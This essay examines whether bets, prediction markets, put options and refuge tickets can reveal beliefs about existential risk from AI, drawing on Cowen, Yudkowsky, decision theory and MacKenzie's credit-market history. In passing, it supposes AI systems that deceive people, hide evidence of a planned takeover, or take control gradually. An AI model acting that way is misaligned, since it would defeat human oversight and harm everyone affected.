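# Pricing existential risk from AI with bets, prediction markets and asset prices

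## How a price is read as a probability

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers, executives and commentators disagree widely about how probable this is, and a few economists have asked the more worried among them to back their estimates with money. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University has pushed hardest for this. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he urges people who expect a catastrophe to buy put options, which gain value when share prices fall, and he takes their reluctance as a hint about what they really believe. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* (September 2026) answers that there is little point in buying protection against extinction, because the sellers would not survive to pay. The dispute rests on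 the assumption that a price can stand in for a probability, which traders make every day, usually safely.

### Which catastrophe

Existential risk includes human extinction, collapse and disempowerment. In a collapse, some people survive but lose much of their industry, government and trade. A collapse counts as existential only if the survivors never recover. In disempowerment, people stay alive, perhaps even in comfort, but AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can take the power back.

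A philosopher who counts lost futures may judge these outcomes nearly equal, but they are very different for the holder of a financial contract. Extinction leaves no holder, and a holder who survives collapse may have no bank, court or currency. After disempowerment she might still have a working bank account, but whether anyone honoured her contract would depend on the systems in charge. The Hindustan Times column jokes that the machines would be tough negotiators but the natural sellers of insurance against their own takeover, because they would be the big winners from it.

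People who quote probabilities of doom often blur these outcomes. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), collects several examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has repeatedly said 25% (and once 10%), but his figure also includes futures in which things merely "go really, really badly". In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Smith reproduces, about a third gave a probability of 10% or more to extinction or similar outcomes, so their answers also cover more than extinction.

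As a hypothetical example, someone might put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 25%, made up of 5% for extinction and 20% for permanent rule by machines. An extinction contract trading at 5 cents would then match that person's view. A journalist who compared the 5 cents with the 25% would wrongly report a large disagreement.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary finance.

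- A binary contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. A buyer who pays 10 cents stands to gain 90 cents or lose 10.
- Odds give the same information as a ratio of possible winnings to stake. Risking 10 cents to win 90 is a bet at 9 to 1.
- The implied probability is the probability that an observer reads off a price on the assumption that nothing else affects the price. For 10 cents on a $1 contract it is 10%.
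- A short position is a holding that gains when an asset's price falls. An investor borrows a share, sells it for $100, buys it back later at $60, returns it, and keeps $40 before fees.
- A put option is the right to sell an asset at a set price until a set date. The right to sell a $100 share at $80 might cost $2; if the share drops to $50 the option is worth $30, and if the share stays above $80 the buyer loses the $2. Traders call such an option "out of the money" because the set price is below today's.
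- The real interest rate is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. A bond that yields 5% while people expect 3% inflation has a real yield of about 2%.
- A hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through twenty years is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82%.

The hazard rate is the least familiar of these and the easiest to get wrong. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as calling a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" a reasonable number. If the danger were the same every year, the yearly hazard rate *h* would satisfy (1 − *h*)^20 = 0.90, which makes *h* about 0.53%, or roughly one chance in 190. Hinton presumably does not think the danger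 is the same every year. A rate that starts near zero and climbs steeply can give the same 10%, but it puts less of the risk in the first five years, which matters a great deal when pricing a five-year contract. *The Problem* also quotes Hinton, from April 2024, as putting the existential threat at more than 50%. As quoted, that figure does not specify a period, so no one can convert it into a hazard rate or compare it with the price of a contract that expires.

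### Why ten cents means ten percent

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if it rains in London next Saturday trades at 10 cents. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 15% buys, because she expects to get back 15 cents on average for every 10 she spends. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% sells, because he receives 10 cents now and expects to pay out 5 cents on average. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the price settles where neither side's money is enough to move it. Anyone who knows better than the market can profit by correcting the price. This is the main reason to take the price seriously as a probability, and a good one, but it depends on several conditions that usually go unmentioned because they hold so reliably for a bet on London rain.

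Somebody has to rule on whether the event happened, which traders call resolution. A weather station's readings can settle a bet on rain, but no one could make the ruling after extinction. Disempowerment is hard to resolve because its definition includes the word "permanent". A contract on it would have to stay open forever or settle on a proxy that its drafters chose, in which case traders would be pricing the proxy.

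The price also depends on whether buyers expect the loser to pay. An exchange can ensure payment by taking the seller's 90 cents in advance, but two private bettors have only a promise. If buyers think a seller would default half the time when the event occurs, they will pay only 5 cents for a contract on a 10% event. An observer who sees that price cannot tell whether the traders think the event has a 5% chance or doubt that the seller will pay. This danger, called counterparty risk, should be measured by the seller's chance of defaulting if the event occurs, rather than the overall chance of default. A seller who would be solvent in 99 futures out of 100 is no use to the buyer if the contract comes due only in the remaining one.

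A dollar also has to be worth the same to its holder whichever way the event goes. Let *p* be the buyer's probability, *q* the price, *a* the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and *b* its value if the event does not happen. Buying one contract gains her 1 − *q* dollars in the first case and costs her *q* dollars in the second. The highest price she will pay is the one at which these balance:

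*p* × *a* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *b* × *q*

so that

*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the price is *p*. When they differ, the price no longer matches her belief. If *p* is 10%, a buyer for whom a dollar is worth twice as much after the event will pay up to 18 cents. A homeowner buying fire insurance is in roughly this position. A buyer for whom a dollar is worth half as much after the event will pay only about 5 cents. As *a* approaches zero, so does the price, whatever the value of *p*, which is the basis for the complaint that a contract on extinction is worth nothing to its buyer.

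Traders also need a return for the time their money is tied up. Otherwise, those with a better estimate will leave a wrong price alone, because their money would earn more in a savings account.

The last condition is that informed people trade enough to affect the price. Even then, a price contains less information than it seems to. At a price of 10 cents, buyers put up 10 cents of each dollar of payout and sellers put up the other 90. If every trader stakes the same sum, one trader in ten has an estimate above 10% and the rest have estimates below it. That one trader may think the probability is 12%, or may be certain. A 10-cent price is therefore equally consistent with broad agreement at around 10% and with a small, convinced minority betting against a majority that thinks the whole idea is nonsense. For AI, the second seems more realistic. If traders size their stakes in other ways, the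 price can be an average of their estimates, weighted by wealth. The correct reading therefore depends on how traders size their stakes, which an outsider usually cannot see.

Hindustan Times raises a more basic doubt, an old one in economics. "Risk" properly means a danger whose probabilities someone can quantify, and the dangers of AI are too new and poorly understood for that, so neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know what a policy should cost. This objection is stronger for insurance than for bets, because insurers want a record of past losses before quoting a premium. People bet on elections and corporate takeovers, which are one-offs in some ways, and the prices are still useful. The lack of a record probably harms a betting market indirectly. Markets correct themselves because some traders know more than others, and it is hard to say which traders would know more about whether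 AI will end the world.

A further difficulty with shares and bonds is that their payoff is not a fixed dollar. The Hindustan Times column reports that worry about AI-enabled hacking has helped to lift the shares of CrowdStrike, a cyber-security firm, which more than doubled in six months to nearly 200 times forecast earnings. Investors may think that attacks are twice as likely, or that they are as likely as before but worth twice as much to CrowdStrike, or they may simply be excited about technology stocks. The share price reflects the worry, but no one can convert it into a probability.

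### What the bet is for

People who discuss pricing existential risk tend to have one of four purposes in mind, often without saying which: testing whether a person is sincere, learning that person's probability, pooling what many people know, or buying protection. An instrument can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another.

Tabarrok once called a bet "a tax on bullshit". A bet or investment tests sincerity only if a bluffer would lose enough money on it to hurt. This is why Cowen, in Marginal Revolution, gives little credit for owning shares. Someone can be totally wrong about the world and still earn a normal return on them, so in his view only short positions are revealing. The blog Strange Loop Canon records a common reply, that the worriers did act on their beliefs by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and got rich. Those purchases are decent evidence that they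 sincerely expected AI to be a big deal, but very little evidence about whether they expected to die of it.

A single bet gives only a bound on one person's probability. Someone who pays 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens has shown that her estimate is above 10%, but it could be 11% or 90%. To narrow it down, someone has to offer her a series of prices and see where she switches from buying to selling. The stakes can be small. A $5 bet between friends may elicit a probability quite well, though it hardly tests their sincerity.

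Stock-market trades are a poor guide to how likely a trader thinks extinction is. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) answers Cowen by reporting that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as buying Nvidia or out-of-the-money call options on index funds. Those options are rights to buy at a price above today's, and they pay off if the whole market soars. As Yglesias describes the safety thesis, AI capabilities will accelerate in a way that transforms the world, and this carries a nontrivial chance of extinction. The Nvidia and option trades follow from the expected acceleration, while the risk of extinction motivates the policy recommendations. Yglesias grants that the difference between a 5% and an 85% chance of extinction matters mathematically, but an observer could still have a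 hard time telling from two people's brokerage accounts which of them believed 85%.

A market can pool information even if none of its traders believe that AI is an existential risk. A trader with no interest in AI who notices that a price overreacts to headlines improves it by trading against the swings. But pooling information does require many traders. If one rich person sincerely offers to buy at 50 cents and nobody else trades, the public learns only that person's opinion.

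Someone buying protection wants money if the bad outcome happens and, like a homeowner buying insurance, will knowingly pay more than the odds justify. Protection can therefore work perfectly even when its price overstates the danger. For people who fear AI-enabled hacking and fraud, a Hindustan Times column suggests credit-default swaps, contracts that pay when a borrower defaults, on the debt of regional banks. These might well pay out while the holder is alive and dollars still buy things. The column calls the most extreme dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable", which seems right as a point about protection.

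It does not fully answer the demand in Cowen's August post, which is largely a test of sincerity. A pessimist who accepts that no trade will protect her from extinction can still be asked why she won't make one to show that she means what she says. She has a good answer if the trade could pay only after extinction, but a weaker one if signs of doom would start to move markets while she still had time to collect, as the Hindustan Times column presents Cowen's reasoning.

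## Why a contract that pays after extinction has no value to its buyer

The argument that a pessimist has nothing to gain from a contract on extinction is easier to test when its steps are written out, because the proposals for getting around it are aimed at different steps.

1. The contract pays only if humanity goes extinct, and so only after everyone is dead.
2. After extinction, a dollar is of no use to the buyer or to anyone she cares about.
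3. A buyer will pay no more for a contract than she expects its payments to be worth to her.
4. So she will pay nothing for this contract, however likely she thinks extinction is.
5. Someone who watches her refuse to buy therefore learns nothing about her estimate.

A contract that pays after extinction has no value to its buyer because extinction kills both her and everyone she cares about. Her own death would not be enough to make the contract worthless. Life insurance pays only after the policyholder dies, and millions of people buy it to provide for their families.

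The weakest assumption is that a contract is worth only what it pays. The holder may hope to resell it or need it to satisfy an accountant, and both cases come up below. She might also buy it to impress an audience, but that would show only that she can afford to lose 20 cents, and someone who thought the risk was negligible could buy it too.

### Four ways for the contract to fail

People who make this objection usually treat four problems as one: the buyer is dead, the seller cannot pay, money buys nothing, and nobody is left to rule on whether the event happened. In a disaster short of extinction, some of these problems can occur without the others.

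| Disaster | Is the buyer alive? | Can the seller pay? | Does money buy anything? | Can anyone resolve the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Collapse with survivors | Perhaps | Probably not | Very little | Informally, without courts |
| AI takeover with humans alive | Yes | Human sellers probably not | Depends on the systems in charge | Perhaps, but not that it is permanent |
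| Disaster killing a tenth of humanity | Nine chances in ten | Many sellers could | Yes | Yes |

A contract that pays after extinction has no value to its buyer because nobody would be alive to receive the payment. This would be true even if the seller handed over gold in advance and the parties programmed a computer in a bunker to detect the end of humanity and release the gold.

After a collapse, the same precautions might be worth something. A store of tinned food near the buyer's home could be worth a great deal to her, though a foreign bank's promise of dollars would probably be useless. Survivors would easily agree that a collapse had happened, but they might not know for generations whether it was permanent.

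After an AI takeover, the buyer is alive and still wants things, so the main problem is the seller. Human insurers would probably be ruined. The victorious AIs imagined as sellers in Hindustan Times would be rich, but no court could make them pay.

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people. If everyone were equally likely to die, a buyer would have a 90% chance of living to collect, and most courts and currencies would probably still work. She might well be poorer and need the money more than she does now, in which case she would pay more for the contract than the probability she assigns to the disaster would justify on its own. The objection therefore fails for disasters on this scale, so it can't be used to dismiss every bet on an AI catastrophe. But someone who expects AI to kill either everybody or nobody would have no reason to buy the contract.

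### What the buyer would pay

Let *p* be the buyer's probability for the event. She hands over the price today and receives the $1 only after the event. Ignoring interest, the most she will pay is

highest price = *p* × (value of a dollar after the event ÷ value of a dollar now).

The earlier formula for a bet gives slightly different numbers because it values her stake at settlement, whereas here she pays now. Both formulas give zero when a dollar is worth nothing after the event.

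Suppose a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, and a buyer thinks the chance is 20%. She will pay up to 20 cents if a dollar would be worth as much to her after the event as it is now, up to 2 cents if it would be worth a tenth as much, and nothing if it would be worth nothing. Someone who thinks the chance is only 2% but would value the dollar in full will also pay up to 2 cents. So will someone who is certain of the event but expects a dollar afterwards to be worth a fiftieth of a dollar today. An observer who sees only the 2 cents cannot tell these buyers apart.

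Doubts about payment further reduce what a buyer would pay. If she gives the event a 20% chance, expects a dollar to keep half its value afterwards, and thinks there is a 20% chance the seller would pay, the most she would pay for a contract promising one dollar is again 2 cents (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02).

A contract on existential catastrophe in general has a related problem, because what a buyer will pay does not reflect her estimate of extinction. The hypothetical person from earlier gives 5% to extinction and 20% to permanent rule by machines. If a dollar under the machines would be worth a tenth of a dollar now, she will pay 2 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, all of it for the chance of machine rule. If she raises her estimate of extinction to 50% and keeps the other at 20%, she will still pay 2 cents.

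The seller has nothing at stake either, because he will be dead when payment is due. He should therefore accept any price above zero, whether he thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million or nine in ten. Even a convinced pessimist should be happy to sell extinction contracts at a cent each and spend the proceeds. He would be less willing if an exchange demanded collateral, because he might not live to get it back. Bets that pay the pessimist in advance rely on the same fact. Without collateral, the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest are both zero, however much they agree or disagree about the danger.

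### Why bets alone cannot separate belief from value

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the odds she will accept on it. His essay *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, also gave axioms for choice that together imply the laws of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar view. He is commonly read as defining a degree of belief by how a person bets or would bet, as *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* describes.

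*Probabilism*, a text on this approach, compares offering bets to putting objects on a balance scale, with the £1 prize as the unit of measurement, like the standard kilogram. The weakness is that the value of £1 to the bettor may depend on the event, whereas a kilogram is useful as a standard only if it weighs the same every time.

The philosopher Jean Baccelli works through an example of this in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015). The example comes from a letter by the economist Robert Aumann to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theorem is the standard modern account of how choices reveal probabilities. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith may be a surgeon himself, so his opinion is worth having. A decision theorist tries to discover that opinion by letting him bet on the result. Mr Smith thinks his wife is equally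 likely to live or die.

Suppose a man believes his wife's operation is as likely to fail as to succeed, and that if she died he would be too devastated for any sum of money to matter to him. He would never bet on the operation failing, so Savage's method, which infers probabilities from a person's choices between bets, would assign failure a probability of zero. If he would instead value each dollar half as much after her death, the method would put the probability of failure at one in three, even though he believes it is one in two.

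Varying the stakes exposes the mistake in another version of the example, in which Mr Smith would become more cautious about money as a widower. When the prize is 9, he would rather bet on the operation's failure than on an event that he thinks has a one-in-ten chance and that can happen only if his wife lives. His preference reverses when the prize is 100. The decision theorist can tell from this inconsistency that something is wrong. But the devastated husband is consistent at every stake and satisfies all of Savage's conditions. His choices are the same as those of a man who is certain that the operation will succeed.

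Like the devastated husband, a pessimist offered a contract on extinction would have no use for the payout, though the reason is her own death rather than grief. As Baccelli concludes, a person's willingness to bet on an event proves only that she gives it some probability above zero. Even to infer that someone who pays 10 cents for a contract that pays a dollar thinks the chance is at least 10%, we have to assume that a dollar is worth no more to her if the event happens.

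Small stakes do not solve the problem either. De Finetti had argued that if the sums are small, an expert's attitude to money hardly affects the probabilities she reveals. In *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, Kadane and Winkler (1987) found that the rest of her fortune must also be independent of the event. Their 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), compares lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules (formulas that reward a forecaster for the accuracy of her stated probability). All three can give the wrong probability when the expert has other stakes in the event and the value of an extra dollar depends on how rich she is. Some of the most extreme errors appear in an example of a market in equilibrium, so a market may not cancel out individual quirks. A $5 bet between friends can work well for an election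 that neither cares much about, but everyone has other stakes in whether humanity goes extinct.

The economist Jacques Drèze worked on the same difficulty, starting with his 1958 doctoral dissertation. In calculations of expected utility, the probability of an outcome and the value of money in it appear only as a product. In a later paper, Drèze describes them as "jointly, but not separately, identified". Halving the probability of an outcome and doubling the value of money in it, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, leaves every choice the same.

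Drèze looks for extra evidence that could separate the two. He imagines a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. The sailor might escape the storm, suffer minor damage or lose his mast. An observer cannot tell from his bets on these outcomes how likely he thinks they are. But the sailor can also take on a volunteer crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. By seeing how his choices change when the probabilities change, the observer can sometimes work out how likely he thinks each outcome is. Drèze admits that the full conditions are strict and that most situations will probably not meet them. Extinction does not meet them, at least when the prizes are money, because the method needs pairs of bets that differ in value to the sailor by the same amount in every outcome, and no sum of money makes a difference to anyone after extinction.

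Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement a person's real bets with hypothetical choices. Roughly, they ask what she would choose if the outcomes had certain stated probabilities. Because the questioner supplies the probabilities, her answers show how much money matters to her in each outcome, and dividing this out of her real bets leaves her beliefs. The method requires her real and hypothetical preferences to be consistent with each other. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, by Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin, objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, though an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler avoids this. The method has a more basic problem with extinction, because the value of money in that outcome is zero and can't be divided out.

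Baccelli thinks any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices. This is awkward for people who demand bets because they distrust talk, since they have to ask the bettor questions and trust her answers when an event changes what money is worth.

### Selling before the end

A buyer could still profit by selling the contract before extinction. If she expects the danger to become clearer, she can buy at 2 cents, wait for other people to become alarmed, and sell at 10. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests a similar method, in which people bet now on how others will bet closer to the events, when they should know more. The post calls this method indirect and imperfect.

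The prospect of resale doesn't give value to a contract that pays only on extinction, provided that traders understand what they are buying. Suppose the contract expires at the end of 2030. On the last day, an informed trader won't buy it, because it will pay nothing if the world survives and nothing useful if it doesn't. On the day before, an informed trader knows that she won't be able to resell it tomorrow, so she won't buy it either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier day back to the present. Later traders may know far more about the danger, but they have no reason to act on that knowledge by buying a worthless contract.

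Enough confused or playful traders could keep the price above zero for years, and someone who guessed next month's headlines could profit by selling to them. A contract with no expiry date could trade indefinitely as a collectible, because backward induction needs a last day to start from. In these cases the price depends on what traders expect other traders to pay. It might rise when the public is worried, but no eventual payment would pull it back towards the actual probability of extinction.

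If the contract also pays in milder disasters, the last buyer has a reason to want it. Put options work this way when the market crashes before the catastrophe, and Cowen's argument depends on that order of events. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* observes that many existential disasters would either leave survivors or take time to reach extinction, as when a nuclear winter causes a series of failures. Markets might keep working for part of that time. But the holder also needs time to spend her winnings, so a payment a few days before extinction is worth little more to her than one after it.

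The post gives more weight to the concern that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct them. Markets would struggle to do so because a trader who consistently underestimates the risk of extinction would not be alive to lose money if it happened.

The price of a contract that covers milder disasters can also be misleading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. A buyer thinks there is a 5% chance of a disaster of that size with survivors and a 15% chance of extinction. If she assumes that she would be among the survivors and that a dollar would keep its value for them, she will pay up to 5 cents. Later she decides that a disaster is less likely to leave survivors and changes her estimates to 2% and 18%. She will now pay only 2 cents, although she still puts the total chance of a disaster at 20% and thinks extinction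 is more likely than before.

### The end-of-the-world trade

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks regularly bought protection that they did not expect anyone to honour, a practice the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in *End of the world trade* in the London Review of Books. The protection covered the safest slice, or tranche, of large companies' debt. In a simplified example from *The absurdity of the leveraged super senior trade*, a bank with a $125 million portfolio bears the first $25 million of losses itself and buys insurance against anything beyond that. It would probably take a second great depression to cause losses that large.

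The contracts MacKenzie studied would pay only if about a third of Europe's leading investment-grade companies, or half of North America's, defaulted. He asked an investment banker what could cause this in North America. The banker ruled out every natural disaster short of an asteroid strike and could think only of "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington". Ten million dollars of cover normally cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year. By early November 2007 the quoted price was $20,000 to $30,000, and large amounts were hard to buy from anyone the banker trusted. If one reads these prices as probabilities and assumes the contract would pay in full, the yearly chance of the catastrophe had risen from about one in 4,000 to one in 400.

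But the buyers wanted protection to offset smaller movements in the credit market, not for the payout. As MacKenzie explains, they had no reason to think that the seller would survive a disaster on that scale. They also had to show that they had bought protection before they could record the profits on their other deals, on which their bonuses depended. Even a contract with a bond insurer was worth having for this purpose, although the insurer would almost certainly be insolvent well before the payment was due.

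MacKenzie accepts that the crisis had made a general economic failure more likely, but he attributes much of the movement in prices to pressures inside the market. Investors had sold around $100 billion of this protection in a form that multiplied their gains and losses by about ten. Many of these deals required the protection to be bought back if they reached a certain threshold, and fear of reaching it was enough to disturb prices. At times the price made sense only if one company's default would cause almost all the others to default, which he calls utterly implausible.

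Few traders sold at these prices, although selling looked like an excellent long-term bet. Banks had to revalue their contracts at current market prices, so a seller would show a loss if the price rose further, even if no company ever defaulted. He might lose his bonus and would typically have to transfer collateral to the buyer. Pension funds, which were under less pressure to revalue, had started to sell by the time MacKenzie wrote.

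The trade does not refute the argument about resale, again because of the collateral. The price responded to ordinary trouble in the credit market, so a buyer could receive collateral while banks were still open. No such milder trouble would move the price of a pure extinction contract, unless its traders decided to treat some other event that way. MacKenzie's case does show that people may pay for more than the final payment. It also gives a reason for caution about reading the price as a probability, since much of the price came from accounting rules and forced trades.

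### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that nobody would be left to collect on a bet about the end of the world. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposes trading places in a shelter instead, because people can own them now and they stay valuable as close to the end as possible.

His example is a refuge in a mine with years of food and power. Its residents would be forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and it would open every six months for supplies and new people. A ticket would give its owner one of the amateur places for a set period. The organisers would auction tickets years in advance, and people would then trade them in a subsidised market. In the formula, the payment is a place in the refuge, which is worth more after the disaster than before it, so a person who fears the disaster has a reason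 to buy a ticket.

Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. *Compare Refuge, Resort*, written a few years later, tries to remove these influences by pairing each refuge with a "resort" that is about as comfortable but offers little protection. The resort could be a cheap hotel near an airport, with the refuge dug underneath. Hanson's indicator is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. Changes in interest rates could hardly explain a rise from 1.2 to 3, since they affect both kinds of ticket. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

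The tickets could also depend on policy, with some valid only if a government had started a geo-engineering programme by a certain date and others only if it had not. If refuge tickets were worth fewer resort tickets with the programme than without it, this would suggest that traders thought the programme made a serious disaster less likely. Hanson wants the system mainly for this sort of policy advice.

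A commenter on the original proposal predicted that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a real emergency. Hanson later answered the worry about unhonoured tickets by saying that a substantial chance of admission is enough to produce useful prices. The comparison between policies goes wrong only if traders expect a policy to change the chance that the refuge will honour its tickets. This seems a good defence of the comparisons, but it is less helpful for estimating the actual probability of a disaster. Another commenter complained that the price would be biased because it would reflect many things besides the end of the world.

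The price of a place in a refuge also depends on how much people want to survive in a mine with 79 others after civilisation has gone. Two people who agree about the danger may therefore bid very different amounts, and comparing refuges with resorts does not remove this difference. Drèze's problem applies to a bed in a refuge as it does to a dollar, because the bid reflects both how likely the buyer thinks the catastrophe is and how much the buyer would value the payoff if it happened.

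A refuge ticket also covers only the disasters that the refuge can withstand. A sealed mine is a sensible defence against a pandemic, but it might not protect anyone for long against AI systems trying to kill everyone. Hanson suggests building several grades of refuge, so that the differences in ticket price would indicate how severe a disaster traders expected. Even the strongest refuge would be useless in a disaster that killed everyone inside, so a trader who came to expect such a disaster would have good reason to sell her ticket.

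## Cowen's case for short positions and put options

Cowen's challenge is older than the current AI boom. In *AI #88*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a man who heard Cowen speak in July 2008 and remembers him citing thirty-year mortgage rates as evidence that a catastrophe was unlikely.

Cowen put the argument in writing around 21 October 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*. At a conference in Berkeley, several people who expect AI to kill everyone had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because the AI would deceive us. He replied that someone who cannot profit from the apocalypse itself can still profit from the signs of deterioration before it, by shorting some markets or betting on larger price swings. Someone with no use for the money, he added, can send it to Somalia and relieve suffering there for a few years.

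In the last week of that month he followed up with Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. Cowen admires how quickly they learn new subjects, but says he has never met one who understands finance equally well. When he asks whether they have thought about shorting the market, he hears answers that he calls "first-order wrong", by which he means that people use them to dispose of the question. He lists ten:

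1. Why should I have to gamble?
2. My friends and I made a lot of money on Nvidia, so there is already evidence that we are right.
3. I don't know how to short the market, and amateurs shouldn't try.
4. Did share prices predict Hitler and the war?
5. How could I collect if the end is sudden and the AI has a reason to deceive us?
6. I don't know when the end will come.
7. I can earn much more by holding Nvidia.
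8. I'm not buying shares anyway.
9. I won't need money if the world is about to end.
10. If the world survives, things will be wonderful.

Cowen rebuts only the first of these answers, saying that a short position is a hedge rather than a gamble for someone with the pessimist's other beliefs. He leaves the rest to the reader, and some are easy to rebut. Owning no shares is different from gaining when they fall, and someone who has learned the details of mosquito nets and asteroid risk can also learn how an option works. The answers that the end may be sudden, that its date is unknown and that money would be useless are stronger than he allows.

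His demand has become more modest over time. In a note added to the second post, he told critics to keep buying puts with a small percentage of their wealth. He said they didn't have to borrow money to increase the bet, though a real pessimist should. In an August 2026 Marginal Revolution post, he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts far out of the money and keeping the rest of the portfolio in ordinary long positions. He also wrote that he was close to agreeing with the speculator Victor Niederhoffer, who thought an investor should never be short overall. Buying puts answers the common complaint that a short seller can lose far more than she put in if prices keep rising, because the buyer of a put can lose only what she paid for it.

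The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the ways AI could kill everyone include an earlier period of visible trouble.
2. Share prices would fall sharply in that period, while markets were open and money was still useful.
3. Puts would then pay enough to be worth buying, on the pessimist's own estimates.
4. Few of the people who say they are worried buy them.
5. So they do not fully believe what they say.

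Cowen puts a "perhaps" in front of the conclusion.

### Would there be any warning?

Cowen's argument depends on there being time between the first panic and extinction, because a contract that pays only after extinction is worthless to its buyer. He thinks many, and possibly almost all, of the bad scenarios include such a period.

In Marginal Revolution, Cowen argues against predicting a sudden end with no earlier fall in prices. That prediction implies that neither events nor arguments will have convinced the marginal investors, whose trades move the price. The pessimist is therefore predicting that her own ideas will stop spreading. Cowen asks what she knows that convinces her today, if the next twenty years of evidence would convince nobody else.

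This is a good question for someone who expects evidence to accumulate over two decades, but it has less force against someone who expects only a few years and thinks a capable AI system would take the most care to hide the most persuasive evidence, that it was planning a takeover. She can consistently expect her ideas to spread, but too slowly. They might also reach voters and AI researchers before they reach fund managers.

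Strange Loop Canon starts out on Cowen's side. It argues that people make money in markets by holding an unpopular opinion that others later adopt, so a pessimist who won't trade must believe both that she is right and that nobody will find out in time. It asks why she wouldn't at least keep renewing long-dated puts, unless the only catastrophe she has in mind is almost instantaneous. But it ends by conceding that someone who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on. It also complains that a catastrophe with no detectable difference between the last day and the day before is unfalsifiable, which may be a reason to doubt the forecast but not to doubt that the forecaster believes it.

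How many pessimists expect a sudden end is an empirical question, and at least one pessimist's estimates favour Cowen. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira gives a 50% chance of doom but only a 10% chance of "foom", the usual term for an AI improving itself to overwhelming power very quickly. Even if every foom ended in doom, at least 40 of his 50 percentage points would come from slower routes. But a slower route might not give investors a warning they recognise, because AI systems could gain control gradually by being useful while companies reported excellent profits the whole way.

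### Would share prices fall?

A reply to Cowen from the science journalist Tom Chivers prompted the August post. Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller but real chance that it will kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Yglesias made a similar point in September when he explained why his worried friends gave him bullish advice. He added that, for an investor, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is all a bubble.

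Cowen's answer to Chivers is to hold shares for the boom and a few puts for the disaster. The puts limit the loss in a crash and cost little if the boom continues. In principle, thezvi agrees, if the puts are reasonably priced. But the puts help only in a third kind of future, in which shares crash while people are still alive to benefit. Chivers's two futures do not include this one, and if he thinks it extremely unlikely, he has no reason to buy puts.

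Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger from AI, disputes that someone who foresees a catastrophe can infer how markets will move. In a warning that thezvi reprints, he says it is fair to taunt someone who believes X for not betting on exactly X with a reliable counterparty, but almost never for not following some trading strategy Y, because Y probably loses even if X is true. He says professional traders routinely predict an event correctly but misjudge the market's response. He asks those who are sure that fear of the end of the world would sink share prices what happened to markets during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also notes that the physicist Leo Szilard knew in 1933 that nuclear weapons were possible and did not get rich from it.

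Yudkowsky's best example is Covid. He knows people who saw the pandemic coming and made eight times their money by betting on volatility or against cruise lines, but nobody who predicted that the stock market would drop and then rebound. This supports his case against bets placed years ahead. It also supports Cowen a little, because people who were right about a disaster did find a way to profit shortly before everyone else caught on. A pessimist might reasonably copy them and buy nothing until the trouble looks close.

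A frightening story about AI can make markets fall. In February 2026 a scenario published on Substack, presented as "a scenario, not a prediction", drove down the shares of the software firm ServiceNow, the delivery companies DoorDash and Uber, and payments companies including Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Gizmodo attributed this partly to existing pessimism about software shares. The episode counts against the idea that investors will ignore AI until it is too late. But the fear was about AI making the economy "increasingly weird", and it hurt certain industries. A far out-of-the-money put on a broad index pays only if the damage spreads much further. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) used the episode to make Yudkowsky's point that someone who correctly foresees how a technology will develop may still be unable to predict its economic effects.

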